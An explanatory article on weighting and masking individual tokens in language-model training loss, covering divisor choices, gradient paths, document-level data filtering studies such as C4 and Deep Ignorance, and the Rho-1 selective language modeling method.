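# Token-level loss weighting and masking driven by learned scores

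## How a language model's training loss adds up token by token

Token-level loss weighting is a family of methods for training language models in which some tokens count more than others. A token is a word or a piece of a word, and a language model computes how probable each possible next token is, given the text so far. Ordinary training counts every token equally. These methods instead weight each token using a score computed by a trained model. Some developers want a model to learn more from the same text by skipping tokens that teach it little. Others want a model that can process insults, private strings or hazardous technical detail without being trained to write them.

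### Next-token prediction and the per-token loss

Training runs through a text and, at every point, compares the model's probabilities with the token that actually came next. Write $x_i$ for the $i$-th token, $x_{<i}$ for everything before it, and $\theta$ for the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The loss of token $i$ is

$$\ell_i = -\log p_\theta(x_i \mid x_{<i})$$

with the natural logarithm. A token to which the model gave a probability of 82% has a loss of 0.2. At a probability of about 1.8% the loss is 4.0, and at one in 8,000 it is 9.0. For a passage of $N$ tokens the standard objective is the plain average, $\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \ell_i$, which is the baseline that Lin, Gou and colleagues (2024), in *RHO-1*, set out to improve on.

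The training program then computes the gradient of this average, the direction in which a small change of the parameters would raise the loss fastest, and moves the parameters a small step in the opposite direction. The learning rate sets the size of the step. Because the gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients, each token contributes its own push on the parameters, and the average multiplies each push by the same $1/N$. Tokens still differ in how much they influence the update. At the model's output, the push towards the correct token is proportional to one minus the probability the model already gave it, so a well-predicted token changes the parameters very little.

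Six tokens with invented figures are enough to show the arithmetic. They come from the middle of a longer web page, so even the first token has context before it. The session code is a random string that a website generated for one visit. A real one would split into many tokens, but here it is a single token.

| Token | Loss of the model in training | Loss of the reference model |
|---|---|---|
| "the" | 0.2 | 0.2 |
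| "derivative" | 4.0 | 1.0 |
| "equals" | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| a random session code | 9.0 | 8.8 |
| an insult | 5.0 | 4.6 |
| "because" | 2.0 | 1.2 |

The reference model is a separate language model whose losses serve as a baseline. *RHO-1* chooses tokens by their excess loss, which is the gap between the two columns. The losses in the first column add up to 21.7, so their unweighted average is 3.62. The session code and the insult account for 14.0 of that total, or nearly two thirds. Nobody could predict the session code, and many developers would rather the model did not learn to produce the insult.

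### Weights, masks and what to divide by

The general form gives token $i$ a weight $w_i$ and divides by the sum of the weights:

$$\mathcal{L}_w = \frac{\sum_i w_i\,\ell_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

When every weight is 1, this is the plain average, 3.62. Halving the weight of the insult gives 19.2 divided by 5.5, or 3.49. Loss masking is the special case in which every weight is 0 or 1. Masking only the insult leaves a total of 16.7 over five tokens, or 3.34. The model is unchanged, and the loss drops from 3.62 to 3.34 only because it is averaged over different tokens. A fair comparison of two trained models therefore has to count the same tokens in the same held-out text.

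Dividing 16.7 by all six tokens instead gives 2.78. The gradient then points in the same direction but is five sixths as long, which under plain gradient descent is the same as cutting the learning rate by a sixth. The effect grows with the share of tokens masked. Lin and colleagues kept 60% of tokens when training a 1.1-billion-parameter model and 70% for a 7-billion one, and their formula divides by the number kept. Dividing by all tokens would have shortened the gradient to 60% or 70% of that length. Most large training runs use Adam or a variant of it, which rescales each parameter's step by the recent size of its gradients. This nearly cancels a constant factor, but not one that changes from batch to batch. If one batch keeps 90% of its tokens and the next keeps 20%, dividing by kept tokens gives each kept token in the second batch much more weight, while dividing by all tokens gives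 the second batch less weight overall. Either choice is defensible, but an experiment that lets the divisor change with the mask changes two things at once.

Published formulas don't always specify how to scale the summed token losses. *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data* (Wang, Finlayson and colleagues, 2025), for example, writes its objective as a plain sum over tokens, so the scale depends on the code. In practice, code often uses a library default. According to its documentation, PyTorch's *CrossEntropyLoss* by default divides the sum of the weighted losses by the sum of the weights. It leaves a token out of both sums if the token's label equals a reserved value, −100 unless the user changes it, so a programmer can mask a token by overwriting its label. The built-in weights apply to vocabulary entries, so every occurrence of "because" gets the same weight.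 To weight each occurrence separately, an implementation has to get the individual token losses and apply the weights outside the built-in function.

Splitting a batch can change token weights by accident. When a batch is too big for a graphics card's memory, developers use gradient accumulation, which splits the batch into pieces and adds up their gradients before updating the parameters. Hugging Face's *Fixing Gradient Accumulation* (2024) reports that the company's training code had averaged the pieces' mean losses instead of dividing the total loss by the total number of counted tokens. If the six tokens with the insult masked are split into two pieces of three, the first piece averages 1.9 over three tokens and the second averages 5.5 over two. The mean of those averages is 3.7, but the correct loss is 3.34. This unintentionally gives each token in the first piece a weight of one sixth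 and each kept token in the second a weight of one quarter, when each should get one fifth. Masking makes such mismatches common because it leaves different pieces with different numbers of kept tokens. The training service Fireworks AI now divides by the number of loss-carrying tokens across all pieces by default.

### Where the gradient of a masked token goes

Each token in a training text has two roles. In the target role, the model learns to predict the token, and in the context role, it learns to use the token to predict what follows. *Decoupling Token Roles in Autoregressive Pretraining* (Yuan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) names these roles and reports experiments that separate them. A token's own loss measures only its target role, so masking that loss leaves its context role in place.

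A transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, computes a hidden state for each token, which is a long list of numbers that it refines layer by layer. In every layer, a mechanism called attention lets a position draw on the hidden states of earlier positions. The model then uses the last hidden state at position $i$ to predict token $i+1$, so the loss on the insult arises one step earlier, at the position of the session code. Hugging Face's *Gradient accumulation* notes that the first token of any sequence therefore has no loss. In masking code, the mask also has to shift by one along with the labels. Otherwise, it would drop the loss on "because" or on the session code, and training would still teach the model to produce the insult.

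Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, give a derivation that makes the paths explicit. Pretend that the model has a separate copy of its parameters at each position, $\theta_1, \theta_2, \dots$, with $\theta_i$ processing token $i$. The loss on token $j$ depends on every copy before $j$. Now set all the copies equal again, as they are in a real model, and the chain rule turns the gradient into a double sum. With weights added, and each loss numbered by the token it concerns, it reads

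$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_w = \frac{1}{\sum_j w_j}\sum_j w_j \sum_{i<j} \nabla_{\theta_i}\ell_j$$

The gradient contributions form a grid with a row for each token processed and a column for each token predicted. Setting $w_5 = 0$ for the insult zeroes column 5, removing all the gradient that would have trained the model to produce the insult after "the derivative equals" and the code. Row 5 remains, so the model's processing of the insult still receives gradient from the loss on "because" and on every later kept token whose prediction uses it. The gradient from "because" is quite direct, since the model predicts that word from the insult's hidden state.

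In a longer masked run, the inner tokens also get no direct gradient, because the token after each of them is masked too. Gradient reaches them only through attention from later kept tokens. Wang and colleagues give the example of a flagged span with its loss masked, where the hidden state of a token inside the span changes only in ways that help predict the acceptable tokens that follow. *EKLAV* (2026), a study of training small models to rank search results, relies on the same path when it masks a teacher model's reasoning and trains only on the final answer. *EKLAV* cautions in its appendix that gradient through the masked reasoning does not show that the trained model depends on the reasoning it later writes itself.

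Wu and colleagues tested how much the gradient from later tokens contributes to training by removing it. They trained small transformers on an artificial task in which the right answer at a position was, with some set probability, a sum of ten sine functions of earlier inputs, so it helped to compute each sine early and store it. When the sum was always the answer, ordinary training reached an error of 0.0074, while training without the later-token gradients ended at 1.26, the same error as a model that always outputs zero. On natural language, the difference was small for a model of GPT-2's size and became noticeable at 2.8 billion parameters. This is decent evidence that later losses can shape how a model processes an earlier token, and that they do so more in larger models. It is less direct evidence about masking, which removes the token's own loss and leaves only later losses to shape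 how the model processes it.

### Masking against removal

*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) compares two ways to keep a subject out of a model. Loss masking leaves the unwanted token in the input but sets its loss to zero. Removal replaces it with a special placeholder token, which also has no loss. If the removed token is an insult followed by "because", the model predicts "because" after the placeholder, and no gradient can teach it anything about that particular insult, since the insult never enters the computation.

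Masking and removal have different trade-offs. Masking keeps the context coherent, so the kept tokens remain sensible things to predict, but Rathi and Radford point out that it may let the model build useful internal representations of the material the developer wanted to exclude. This is useful for a developer who wants a model to recognise insults without writing them, but a problem for one trying to keep out knowledge of weapons. Removal avoids that problem but breaks up sentences. If the hidden word is the subject of a clause, the model has to predict the verb without it. Masking also saves no computation in the model's layers, because the masked tokens still have to pass through them.

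### Learned scores, fixed rules and the stages of training

A lot of training code masks tokens by a fixed rule. *EKLAV* masks all of the teacher's reasoning, regardless of content, and Wang and colleagues cite work by Hans and colleagues that drops the loss on random tokens to keep a model from memorising its text word for word. These rules don't assess individual tokens. With a learned score, a trained model computes a number for each token in its context, and a threshold or ranking turns that number into a weight.

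The scores come from several sources. A reference model's loss on each token can be compared with the loss of the model in training. A classifier trained on labelled examples can estimate how likely a token or its sentence is to be toxic, private or about a forbidden subject. The training model's own loss or uncertainty can also serve as the score. Attribution methods estimate how training on a token would affect a chosen goal. In *AlphaToken*, Liu, Wu and Du (2026) score each token of a response by how well its gradient aligns with the gradient of the loss on a small validation set. If the two point the same way, a step that improves the token's prediction also improves the validation loss.

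Liu and colleagues include in that score both the gradient from the token's own loss and the gradient that later tokens send back through it. This is reasonable, because the token's own loss alone understates its influence. Oddly, they then mask the low-scoring tokens, which removes only the first gradient. Gradients from later kept tokens still pass through a masked token's hidden state. A token can therefore score high enough to keep its loss because of an effect that training would have had anyway.

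Scores of all these kinds are used at several stages of training. Pretraining starts from random parameters and trains the model to predict the next token over a very large body of raw text. Rathi and Radford pretrain models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. Continual pretraining trains an already pretrained model on more raw text, often to move it towards one subject. Lin and colleagues, for instance, trained TinyLlama, an open 1.1-billion-parameter model, on 15 billion tokens from mathematical web pages. Fine-tuning comes afterwards and is much shorter. It uses chosen examples, typically a prompt with a good response, and usually only the response counts towards the loss. Lin and colleagues fine-tuned their models on 69,000 worked solutions to mathematical problems.

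A mask's effect depends on when in training it is applied. Masking keeps the model from being trained to predict certain tokens, but it doesn't remove what the model has already learned. A model that saw many insults in pretraining will still be able to produce them after further training with careful masking. Wang and colleagues chose OLMo 1B as their starting model partly because its developers had already filtered toxic text from its training data.

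Precision and recall measure the mistakes that every learned score makes. Precision is the share of flagged tokens that are unwanted, and recall is the share of unwanted tokens that the detector flags. Suppose a developer wants to remove both the session code and the insult from the loss, but the detector flags "derivative" and the insult. Precision and recall are both one half. The false flag removes "derivative", which was probably the most instructive token in the passage, since its loss of 4.0 could fall to about 1.0 based on the reference model. Because the detector missed the session code, the model trains on a random string. Lowering the threshold for a flag usually catches more of the unwanted tokens but also flags more of the wanted ones.

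## What scoring whole documents misses

A filter's precision and recall depend on how much text it classifies at once. In most published work on filtering pretraining data, the filter classifies whole documents and keeps or discards each one in full. For web text, a document is everything scraped from one URL. This approach takes little compute and needs no change to the training code, because the discarded text never reaches the model. But a page with one bad paragraph gets the same treatment as a page that is bad throughout.

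### One score, one threshold

A document filter gives each page a single score and compares it with a threshold. The simplest filter counts occurrences of blocklisted words and discards the page if the count reaches one or two. Other filters use a classifier to estimate the probability that the page is unwanted. Classifiers accept only a limited amount of text at a time, so developers split long pages into chunks, score each chunk and combine the scores. Taking the highest score means one harmful chunk can get the whole page discarded, but averaging can miss a short harmful passage in a long, otherwise harmless page.

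Suppose a corpus has 1,000 documents of 1,000 tokens each, and 50 of the documents contain 40 unwanted tokens each. That makes 2,000 unwanted tokens in a million. The first three rules below use a detector that never mislabels a token, and the last uses a much less accurate one.

| Rule | Tokens lost | Unwanted tokens caught | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discard any document with an unwanted token | 50,000 | 2,000 | 4% | 100% |
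| Discard documents that are more than 10% unwanted | 0 | 0 | undefined | 0% |
| Cut out only the 100-token chunk that holds the unwanted run | 5,000 | 2,000 | 40% | 100% |
| Drop single tokens, with a detector that misses a tenth of them and raises one false flag for each correct one | 3,600 | 1,800 | 50% | 90% |

The first rule discards 48,000 good tokens and the second discards nothing. A better classifier wouldn't improve either rule, because the detector behind both is already perfect. Adjusting the threshold doesn't help much either. Every affected document is 4% unwanted, so a cut-off below 4% discards all 50 and one above 4% keeps all 50. The mediocre token detector loses only 1,800 good tokens.

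The example was chosen to disadvantage document filtering. If the same 2,000 tokens had filled two whole documents, a document filter could have removed exactly those tokens. The error from document filtering therefore depends on how unwanted text is spread over real pages.

### What C4's blocklist removed

The Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, or C4, is an early and well-documented case. Raffel and colleagues built it from the April 2019 snapshot of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and used it to train the language model T5. One of their filters discarded every page containing any word from a list of "bad" words, which was originally made to keep rude words out of a search engine's autocompletions.

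Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, compared the corpus with a version that skipped only the blocklist filter. The blocklist had removed about 8% of the documents, cutting them from 395 million to 365 million, but 21% of the tokens, cutting them from 198 billion to 156 billion. The removed pages averaged around 1,400 tokens and the remaining ones around 430, probably because one listed word is enough to remove a page and longer pages have more chances to contain one.

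Much of what the blocklist removed was harmless. Dodge and colleagues sorted a sample of 100,000 discarded pages into 50 clusters by topic, and only 16 of the clusters, with 31% of the pages, were largely sexual. Others concerned science, medicine, law and politics. They also used a model to classify text into four varieties of English. By its labels, the blocklist had removed 42% of the pages in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, against 6.2% in White-aligned English. The model was trained on tweets, so its labels for web pages are rough, but labelling error is unlikely to explain such a large gap. Dodge and colleagues recommended against using blocklists at all. They also pointed out that hateful text often contains no listed word, so the blocklist also has poor recall.

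This is only partial evidence about mixed documents, because the audit didn't count unwanted tokens within pages. If a word list removes a medical article for using the word "sex", the list is at fault, since the article contains nothing unwanted and a decent document classifier would keep it. But if a long court report quotes one slur, any filter that gives the whole document a single score must either drop the report or keep the slur. The audit can't separate these two kinds of loss. Both still matter, since *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) lists toxic keyword dictionaries among the popular filtering mechanisms.

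### French inside English pages

The unwanted text left in a kept document can be enough to teach a model something. A well-known case happened by accident with GPT-2, OpenAI's 1.5-billion-parameter model. *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu and colleagues, 2019) introduced the model. The researchers trained it on about 8 million web pages, or 40 gigabytes of text, after removing the pages that weren't in English.

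Radford and colleagues then gave the model a few pairs of English and French sentences as examples and asked it to translate. From French into English it scored 11.5 on BLEU, a measure from 0 to 100 of how closely a translation's wording matches a human one. This beat several systems built to translate without paired training text, though the best of those scored 33.5. The result surprised them enough that they ran a language detector over their corpus, which found 10 megabytes of French. That was about one part in 4,000 of the corpus, and roughly 500 times less French than systems trained without paired text usually used.

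The paper includes some of the French that got through filtering. One example is a news story that quotes a Canadian politician's post in French and then translates it. In another, a man explains why he prefers the word "parfum" to "perfume". A filter that assigns one language to each page would correctly label these pages English.

GPT-2's French was still poor. It scored 5 BLEU translating into French, slightly worse than word-by-word substitution using an automatically built dictionary. Radford and colleagues credit much of the better score in the other direction to the model's strong English. The French passages were also unusually useful for learning to translate, since many came with their own translations, and a paragraph of hazardous chemistry may teach a model much less. No one retrained the model without those 10 megabytes to see what would change. The case does show that a page-level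 filter can classify nearly every page correctly and still leave in enough unwanted material for a model to learn from. Rathi and Radford (Radford also led the GPT-2 work) cite it as a reason to filter tokens, along with evidence that a training token's influence varies a lot within a single document.

### What document filters achieve

Document filtering is still useful. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested it by training 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, with and without documents related to biological weapons. As a harmless stand-in for the dangerous knowledge, the paper used WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice questions on biology that has both peaceful and harmful uses.

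Their filter had two stages. The first selected any document containing at least two terms from a blocklist. To build the blocklist, they had a language model extract technical terms, such as names of viruses and laboratory methods, from 15,231 papers on the risky topics. After checking, 6,178 terms remained. The strong version of the filter discarded every selected document. The weaker version passed them to ModernBERT, a small text classifier fine-tuned on about 198,000 labelled documents, and discarded only those that the classifier flagged. The classifier read long documents in chunks, and the filter discarded the whole document if any chunk scored over the threshold.

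O'Brien and colleagues deliberately chose recall over precision. On a labelled test set that included ordinary web pages, the blocklist caught 98% of the relevant documents, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were relevant. Relevant documents made up over a third of that test set but are far rarer on the web. In the actual pretraining data, the blocklist discarded 8.42% of some 410 million documents. Adding the classifier with a threshold of 0.5 would have discarded 0.94%. If the classifier is roughly right, about eight in nine of the documents the blocklist removed were probably fine. These figures count documents, and the share of unwanted tokens in the discarded text must be lower still, unless every relevant document is relevant throughout.

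Each model trained on 500 billion tokens of web text and then, in a phase called annealing, on 50 billion tokens of richer material. The table gives accuracy on two versions of the biology test and the average over four general benchmarks. In the multiple-choice version, the prompt includes all four answers. In the cloze version, it includes only the question, and the model's choice is the answer it gives the highest probability. Random guessing scores 25% on both versions.

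| Filter | Biology, multiple choice | Biology, cloze | General benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Blocklist alone in both phases | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Blocklist alone in pretraining, classifier added in annealing | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |
| Classifier added in both phases | 35.3% | 25.7% | 57.4% |

Filtering reduced the models to chance on the cloze test. On multiple choice, they kept about half of their margin over chance, perhaps because some answers can be guessed from general knowledge. General ability fell slightly or not at all. The classifier's better precision appears to have raised the general average by about two points, but most of that gain comes from one benchmark, which tests predicting the last word of a passage, so it is weak evidence.

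Anyone who downloads a model's weights can fine-tune it on the subject that was filtered out of its training data. O'Brien and colleagues did this for 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of relevant papers, and the filtered models resisted more than ten times as much of this training as models with safeguards added after pretraining. But filtering did not stop a model from using a relevant passage placed in its prompt. Every defence they tried, alone or combined, failed when they fine-tuned the model and also put such passages in its prompt.

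A second study, Anthropic's *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The researchers built several scorers that each give one number per document. One of them, holdout loss, is similar to the excess loss used in *RHO-1* but is computed over whole documents. It flags a document when a model specialised in harmful text predicts it much better than an ordinary model does. Another measures the density of dangerous names, which a short recipe barely raises in a long article.

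Chen and colleagues compared scorers on labelled documents, which they generated by having Claude 3.5 Sonnet answer either harmful or harmless science questions. The best scorer was Claude 3.5 Sonnet itself, prompted with a description of harmful content. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.96. A much smaller fine-tuned classifier scored 0.94 and used little enough compute to run over the whole corpus. But when the researchers added the larger model as a second check on real pretraining data, the resulting models did slightly better on the weapons questions than models trained on unfiltered text. Chen and colleagues suspect that real documents differ from the synthetic ones. They don't name mixed documents as a cause, but their test set probably contains very few of them, because each document answers a single harmful or harmless question.

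Filtering with the fine-tuned classifier alone, at the threshold Chen and colleagues selected, lowered accuracy on harmful questions from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing gets 25%, so the filter removed 2.9 of the 8.7 points that the unfiltered model had above chance, or a third. The models showed no significant loss on general knowledge, prose, code, mathematics, or benign chemistry and biology. The experiment doesn't show whether the remaining two thirds came from documents that the classifier missed, from passages in documents it rightly scored as mostly harmless, or from general science. Chen and colleagues found that the main loss from more aggressive thresholds is in benign chemistry and biology. Finer scoring may not prevent this loss entirely. In a post about GRAM, an experimental method for controlling access to dual-use capabilities, Anthropic warns that some of these capabilities may be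 too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate them cleanly.

Both studies also made up for the discarded text, which makes document filtering look slightly better than it otherwise would. Chen and colleagues drew their filtered corpus from a larger pool so that it had as many examples as the unfiltered one. O'Brien and colleagues trained for slightly more than one pass over the filtered data to reach the same number of tokens. Making up the loss is realistic for general web text, which is plentiful, but less so for good writing on a specialised subject that borders on the forbidden one, where a low-precision filter does the most damage. Rathi and Radford's direct comparison supports this, since their token filters reduced biology ability less than document filters did for the same loss of medical ability.

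### Harder to steer on what it never read

Discarding a document keeps the model from learning either to write its text or to read it. This can cause problems when the developer later wants the model to respond well to such text. Rathi and Radford report that Longpre and colleagues (2024) and Li and colleagues (2025) both found that reducing undesired content in pretraining can make it harder to get a model to refuse correctly on that subject. This is a reason for caution about filtering toxic text, and Wang and colleagues draw a similar lesson from earlier work in which pretraining on toxic data improved a model's ability to recognise and handle harmful requests.

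O'Brien and colleagues, whose own filtering had succeeded, used several methods to attack models that Maini and colleagues had trained on data filtered for harmful content. The filtered models didn't consistently resist fine-tuning better than unfiltered ones, and they were also vulnerable to prompts containing several examples of the unwanted behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues conjecture that filtering works on knowledge, which is precise and comes from a small subset of documents, but not on propensities such as rudeness or willingness to help with a harmful request, which a model can show without any specific knowledge. This fits the results so far, but the studies differ in their models, filters and tests as well as in the kind of content, so testing the conjecture would require an experiment that filters both kinds in the same way.

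### What developers disclose

Rathi and Radford write that most frontier laboratories use basic data filtering as part of their safety work. In August 2025, O'Brien and colleagues reviewed public statements by several frontier developers and found that none gave precise details of what they had filtered, how, how much, or how they had judged the result. OpenAI, for example, writes in the model card for the open-weight model it released that year that it filtered the pretraining data for harmful content, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge" (quoted in Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons*, 2025). Stella Biderman, a co-author of *Deep Ignorance*, told Fortune that the companies keep such details private for competitive reasons and out of concern about copyright. An outsider can't tell from such statements whether a company scores documents, paragraphs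 or something smaller.

Open projects are easier to check, and at least one has scored units smaller than a document. The Allen Institute for AI scored text for toxicity sentence by sentence when it built Dolma, the corpus used to train its OLMo models. According to Wang and colleagues, the developers then removed either entire documents or only the toxic spans. Removing only the spans keeps most of a page that mixes toxic and acceptable text, but Wang and colleagues object that it also damages the document.

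## Rho-1: training on the tokens where a reference model does better

A page that passes every document filter can still contain plenty that isn't worth learning, such as timetables, strings of symbols and bibliographic clutter. In 2024 Lin and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft, tried to skip such material token by token. They trained two existing models further on mathematical web pages, counting the loss on only some of the tokens, and called the resulting models Rho-1. Their paper, *Not All Tokens Are What You Need for Pretraining*, was a runner-up for best paper at NeurIPS. Several later methods for choosing tokens extend Rho-1 or use it as a baseline.

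### Four loss trajectories

Lin and colleagues first measured how the loss on individual tokens changes during ordinary training. They continued pretraining TinyLlama on 15 billion tokens from OpenWebMath, a public collection of mathematical web pages, and saved a copy of the model after every billion. Then they computed each copy's loss on about 320,000 held-out tokens, which gave them a loss curve for each token.

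To sort the curves, they fitted a straight line to each one and compared the loss at its two ends. If the loss had changed by 0.2 or less, they checked whether the token's final loss was above the average for all tokens.

| Trajectory | Share of tokens | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Stays low | 51% | Change of at most 0.2, final loss at or below average |
| Falls from high to low | 26% | Line falls by more than 0.2 |
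| Rises from low to high | 12% | Line rises by more than 0.2 |
| Stays high | 11% | Change of at most 0.2, final loss above average |

About a quarter of the tokens improved noticeably. Lin and colleagues treat the 51% whose loss stayed low as already learned, and suspect that the 11% whose loss stayed high are unpredictable by nature. The loss of many tokens in both groups also fluctuated a lot between checkpoints. Most of these tokens came from messy text such as gibberish, timetables and custom symbols, but conjunctions, word endings and punctuation in normal prose fluctuated too.

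The labels "from high to low" and "stays low" are looser than they sound. A loss that drops by 0.2 means that the token's probability rose by about 22% in relative terms, so if a token's probability rises from 10% to 13%, its loss counts as having fallen "from high to low". A loss that "stays low" may only be below average. In *Advancement or Acceleration* (2026), Wang, Zhang and colleagues trained the same model on 5 billion OpenWebMath tokens, and its average loss on held-out pages was 1.70, which corresponds to a probability of about 18%. A token with a loss just below that average could still improve a lot.

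The curves are only available after training, so choosing tokens during training requires a score that predicts which losses can still fall.

### Selective language modeling step by step

Lin and colleagues' method, selective language modeling, starts with a reference model. For the mathematical experiments, they made this model by training a copy of the base model for three passes on about 0.5 billion tokens of high-quality text, partly synthetic problems and solutions written by GPT models and partly human-curated material. In the main experiments, the model in training starts from the same base model.

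Next, the reference model computes its loss on every token of the large corpus. Write $\ell_i^{\mathrm{ref}}$ for that loss on token $i$. The excess loss is then

$$e_i = \ell_i - \ell_i^{\mathrm{ref}} = \log \frac{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x_i \mid x_{<i})}{p_\theta(x_i \mid x_{<i})}$$

The second form, which Qin, Wang and colleagues (2025) give in *ssToken*, makes the excess loss easier to interpret. A value of 3.0 means that the reference model gave the token about 20 times as much probability as the model in training did.

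The training program then ranks the roughly one million tokens in a batch by excess loss and keeps the top $k$ percent. The training loss is the average loss over the kept tokens, which is $\mathcal{L}_w$ with a weight of 1 for kept tokens and 0 for the rest. With $k$ at 50%, the method keeps three tokens of the six-token passage.

| Token | Loss in training | Reference loss | Excess loss | Kept |
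|---|---|---|---|---|
| "derivative" | 4.0 | 1.0 | 3.0 | yes |
| "because" | 2.0 | 1.2 | 0.8 | yes |
| "equals" | 1.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 | yes |
| an insult | 5.0 | 4.6 | 0.4 | no |
| a random session code | 9.0 | 8.8 | 0.2 | no |
| "the" | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.0 | no |

The loss is (4.0 + 2.0 + 1.5) / 3 = 2.5. Ranking by the model's own loss would have kept the session code, the insult and "derivative", and few developers want the first two in the loss.

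The insult just misses the cutoff, and the method would keep it if it selected two thirds of the tokens instead of half. Excess loss measures only how much better the reference model predicts a token, not whether the token is insulting. A reference model trained on a lot of mathematics is hardly better than its base model at predicting abuse.

The ranking also changes as the model learns. Suppose the loss on "derivative" has dropped to 1.1 and the losses on "because" and "equals" now match the reference model's. If the other three losses haven't moved, the top three are now the insult, the session code and "derivative". A batch of a million tokens will usually contain better tokens to train on. But the method has no absolute cut-off, so it keeps the same share of every batch, whether or not that much of the batch is worth learning.

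Lin and colleagues say that selecting tokens adds no computation during pretraining. That is fair for the ranking, since the training model computes its own losses anyway, but it leaves out training the reference model and running it over the whole corpus. A developer can do the pass over the corpus once in advance because the reference model doesn't change. The 1.1-billion-parameter model was "trained on" 9 billion tokens in the sense that only those counted towards the loss, but it processed all 15 billion.

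### What a high excess loss means

Excess loss is low for two kinds of token. Both models predict "the" well, so there is nothing left to learn from it. Both models fail on the session code, which is probably unpredictable, since the reference model still can't predict it after extra training. "Derivative" has a high excess loss because the reference model, which has the same size and design as the training model, predicts it well, so the token must be learnable from its context. It is also likely to be typical of the curated text, which only the reference model has been trained on. Lin and colleagues give both reasons for preferring such tokens.

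Both models start from the same weights, so at the first training step they differ only by the reference model's three passes over the curated text. A token's excess loss at that step is the amount by which those passes lowered its loss. The method therefore begins by selecting the tokens in OpenWebMath that training on the curated text has already made easier to predict, and it goes on selecting tokens that the model in training predicts less well than the reference model does. Each update raises the model's probability on tokens to which the reference model gives a higher probability, which in effect moves the model towards the reference model's predictions.

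The method can drop learnable text along with the noise. If a mathematics page contains an aside about Euler's travels, the reference model may predict it no better than the model in training does, which makes the excess loss zero or negative. Lin and colleagues found that the loss on unselected tokens rose significantly during selective training on mathematics. They had not observed any harm from this, but they suggest that adding an ordinary pretraining loss on general text and code may prevent overfitting.

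The formula comes from earlier work on choosing whole training examples. In *Prioritized Training on Points that are Learnable, Worth Learning*, Mindermann, Brauner and colleagues (2022) train a model on held-out data and use its loss on each remaining example to estimate the irreducible loss, the part that would remain after training on other data. The reducible loss is the current model's loss minus this estimate. An example that the current model has already learned has a low loss, so its reducible loss is low. A mislabelled example has a high loss, but the model trained on held-out data can't predict the wrong label either, so the subtraction cancels most of that loss.

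The 2021 workshop version of *Prioritized training on points that are learnable, worth learning* describes a selection procedure close to the one in Rho-1. A small model computes the irreducible loss of every training example once. At each step, the training program then draws a large random batch, subtracts the stored irreducible losses from the current losses, and trains only on the examples with the largest differences.

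Lin and colleagues acknowledge that the two scores are mathematically identical. They point out that Mindermann and colleagues worked with at most about a million examples, on tasks such as recognising handwritten digits, while Rho-1 selects among billions of tokens. Lin and colleagues also changed the comparison model's training data, which probably matters more than the scale. A random held-out set has the same mix of content as the rest of the data, so the loss of a model trained on it can be used only to judge whether something is learnable. A curated set also reflects what the developer wants the model to be good at.

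### The 2024 results

Lin and colleagues trained TinyLlama and Mistral-7B, an open 7-billion-parameter model, on 15 billion tokens of OpenWebMath each, once counting all tokens in the loss and once counting only selected tokens. With selection, they kept 60% of tokens for TinyLlama and 70% for Mistral-7B. The tests are few-shot, so the prompt shows a few worked problems before the one to be solved. GSM8K has grade-school word problems, MATH has competition problems, MAWPS has short arithmetic stories, and the MMLU selection has multiple-choice questions on science and mathematics. The table gives accuracy in percent.

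| Test | 1.1B, all tokens | 1.1B, selected | 7B, all tokens | 7B, selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 6.4 | 29.8 | 42.9 | 66.9 |
| MATH | 2.4 | 14.0 | 22.2 | 31.0 |
| MAWPS | 47.7 | 79.8 | 86.1 | 93.9 |
| MMLU, science and mathematics | 23.0 | 24.7 | 52.6 | 54.6 |
| Average of nine tests | 21.6 | 38.1 | 55.8 | 66.2 |

Before this training, TinyLlama averaged 13.4 and Mistral-7B 52.0. Ordinary training added 8.2 and 3.8 points respectively, while selective training added 24.7 and 14.2. With several passes over the corpus, TinyLlama reached 40.9. The gains from selective training are very large for a change that only removes tokens from the loss, but they are uneven. They are largest on word problems and only about two points on multiple-choice questions, where a curated set of worked problems would help least.

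The paper's abstract says that Rho-1 matches DeepSeekMath, a 7-billion-parameter model for mathematics, with 3% of the pretraining tokens. DeepSeekMath trained on 500 billion tokens and averaged 68.4 on the same nine tests, against 66.2 for Rho-1, so their scores are close. The 3% figure covers the 15 billion tokens of web text but excludes the curated text.

To test whether the method works outside mathematics, Lin and colleagues trained TinyLlama on 80 billion tokens of general web text, code and OpenWebMath in the ratio 6:3:1. They trained the reference model on 1.9 billion tokens from open datasets such as Tulu-v2 and OpenHermes-2.5, which consist mainly of instructions and good responses. Across 15 benchmarks, training on selected tokens beat ordinary training by an average of 6.8% (percentage points, going by the paper's usage elsewhere), and by more than 10% in code and mathematics.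 TinyLlama had already trained on most of this text, so ordinary training was a weaker baseline here than it would be with fresh data.

Lin and colleagues chose $k$ empirically. They trained the 1.1-billion-parameter model on 5 billion tokens at several ratios, and keeping about 60% of tokens worked best on GSM8K and MATH. This seems at odds with the loss trajectories, in which only 26% of tokens showed a clear fall in loss. In practice, the method seems to discard the least useful 40% of tokens more than it finds the useful quarter.

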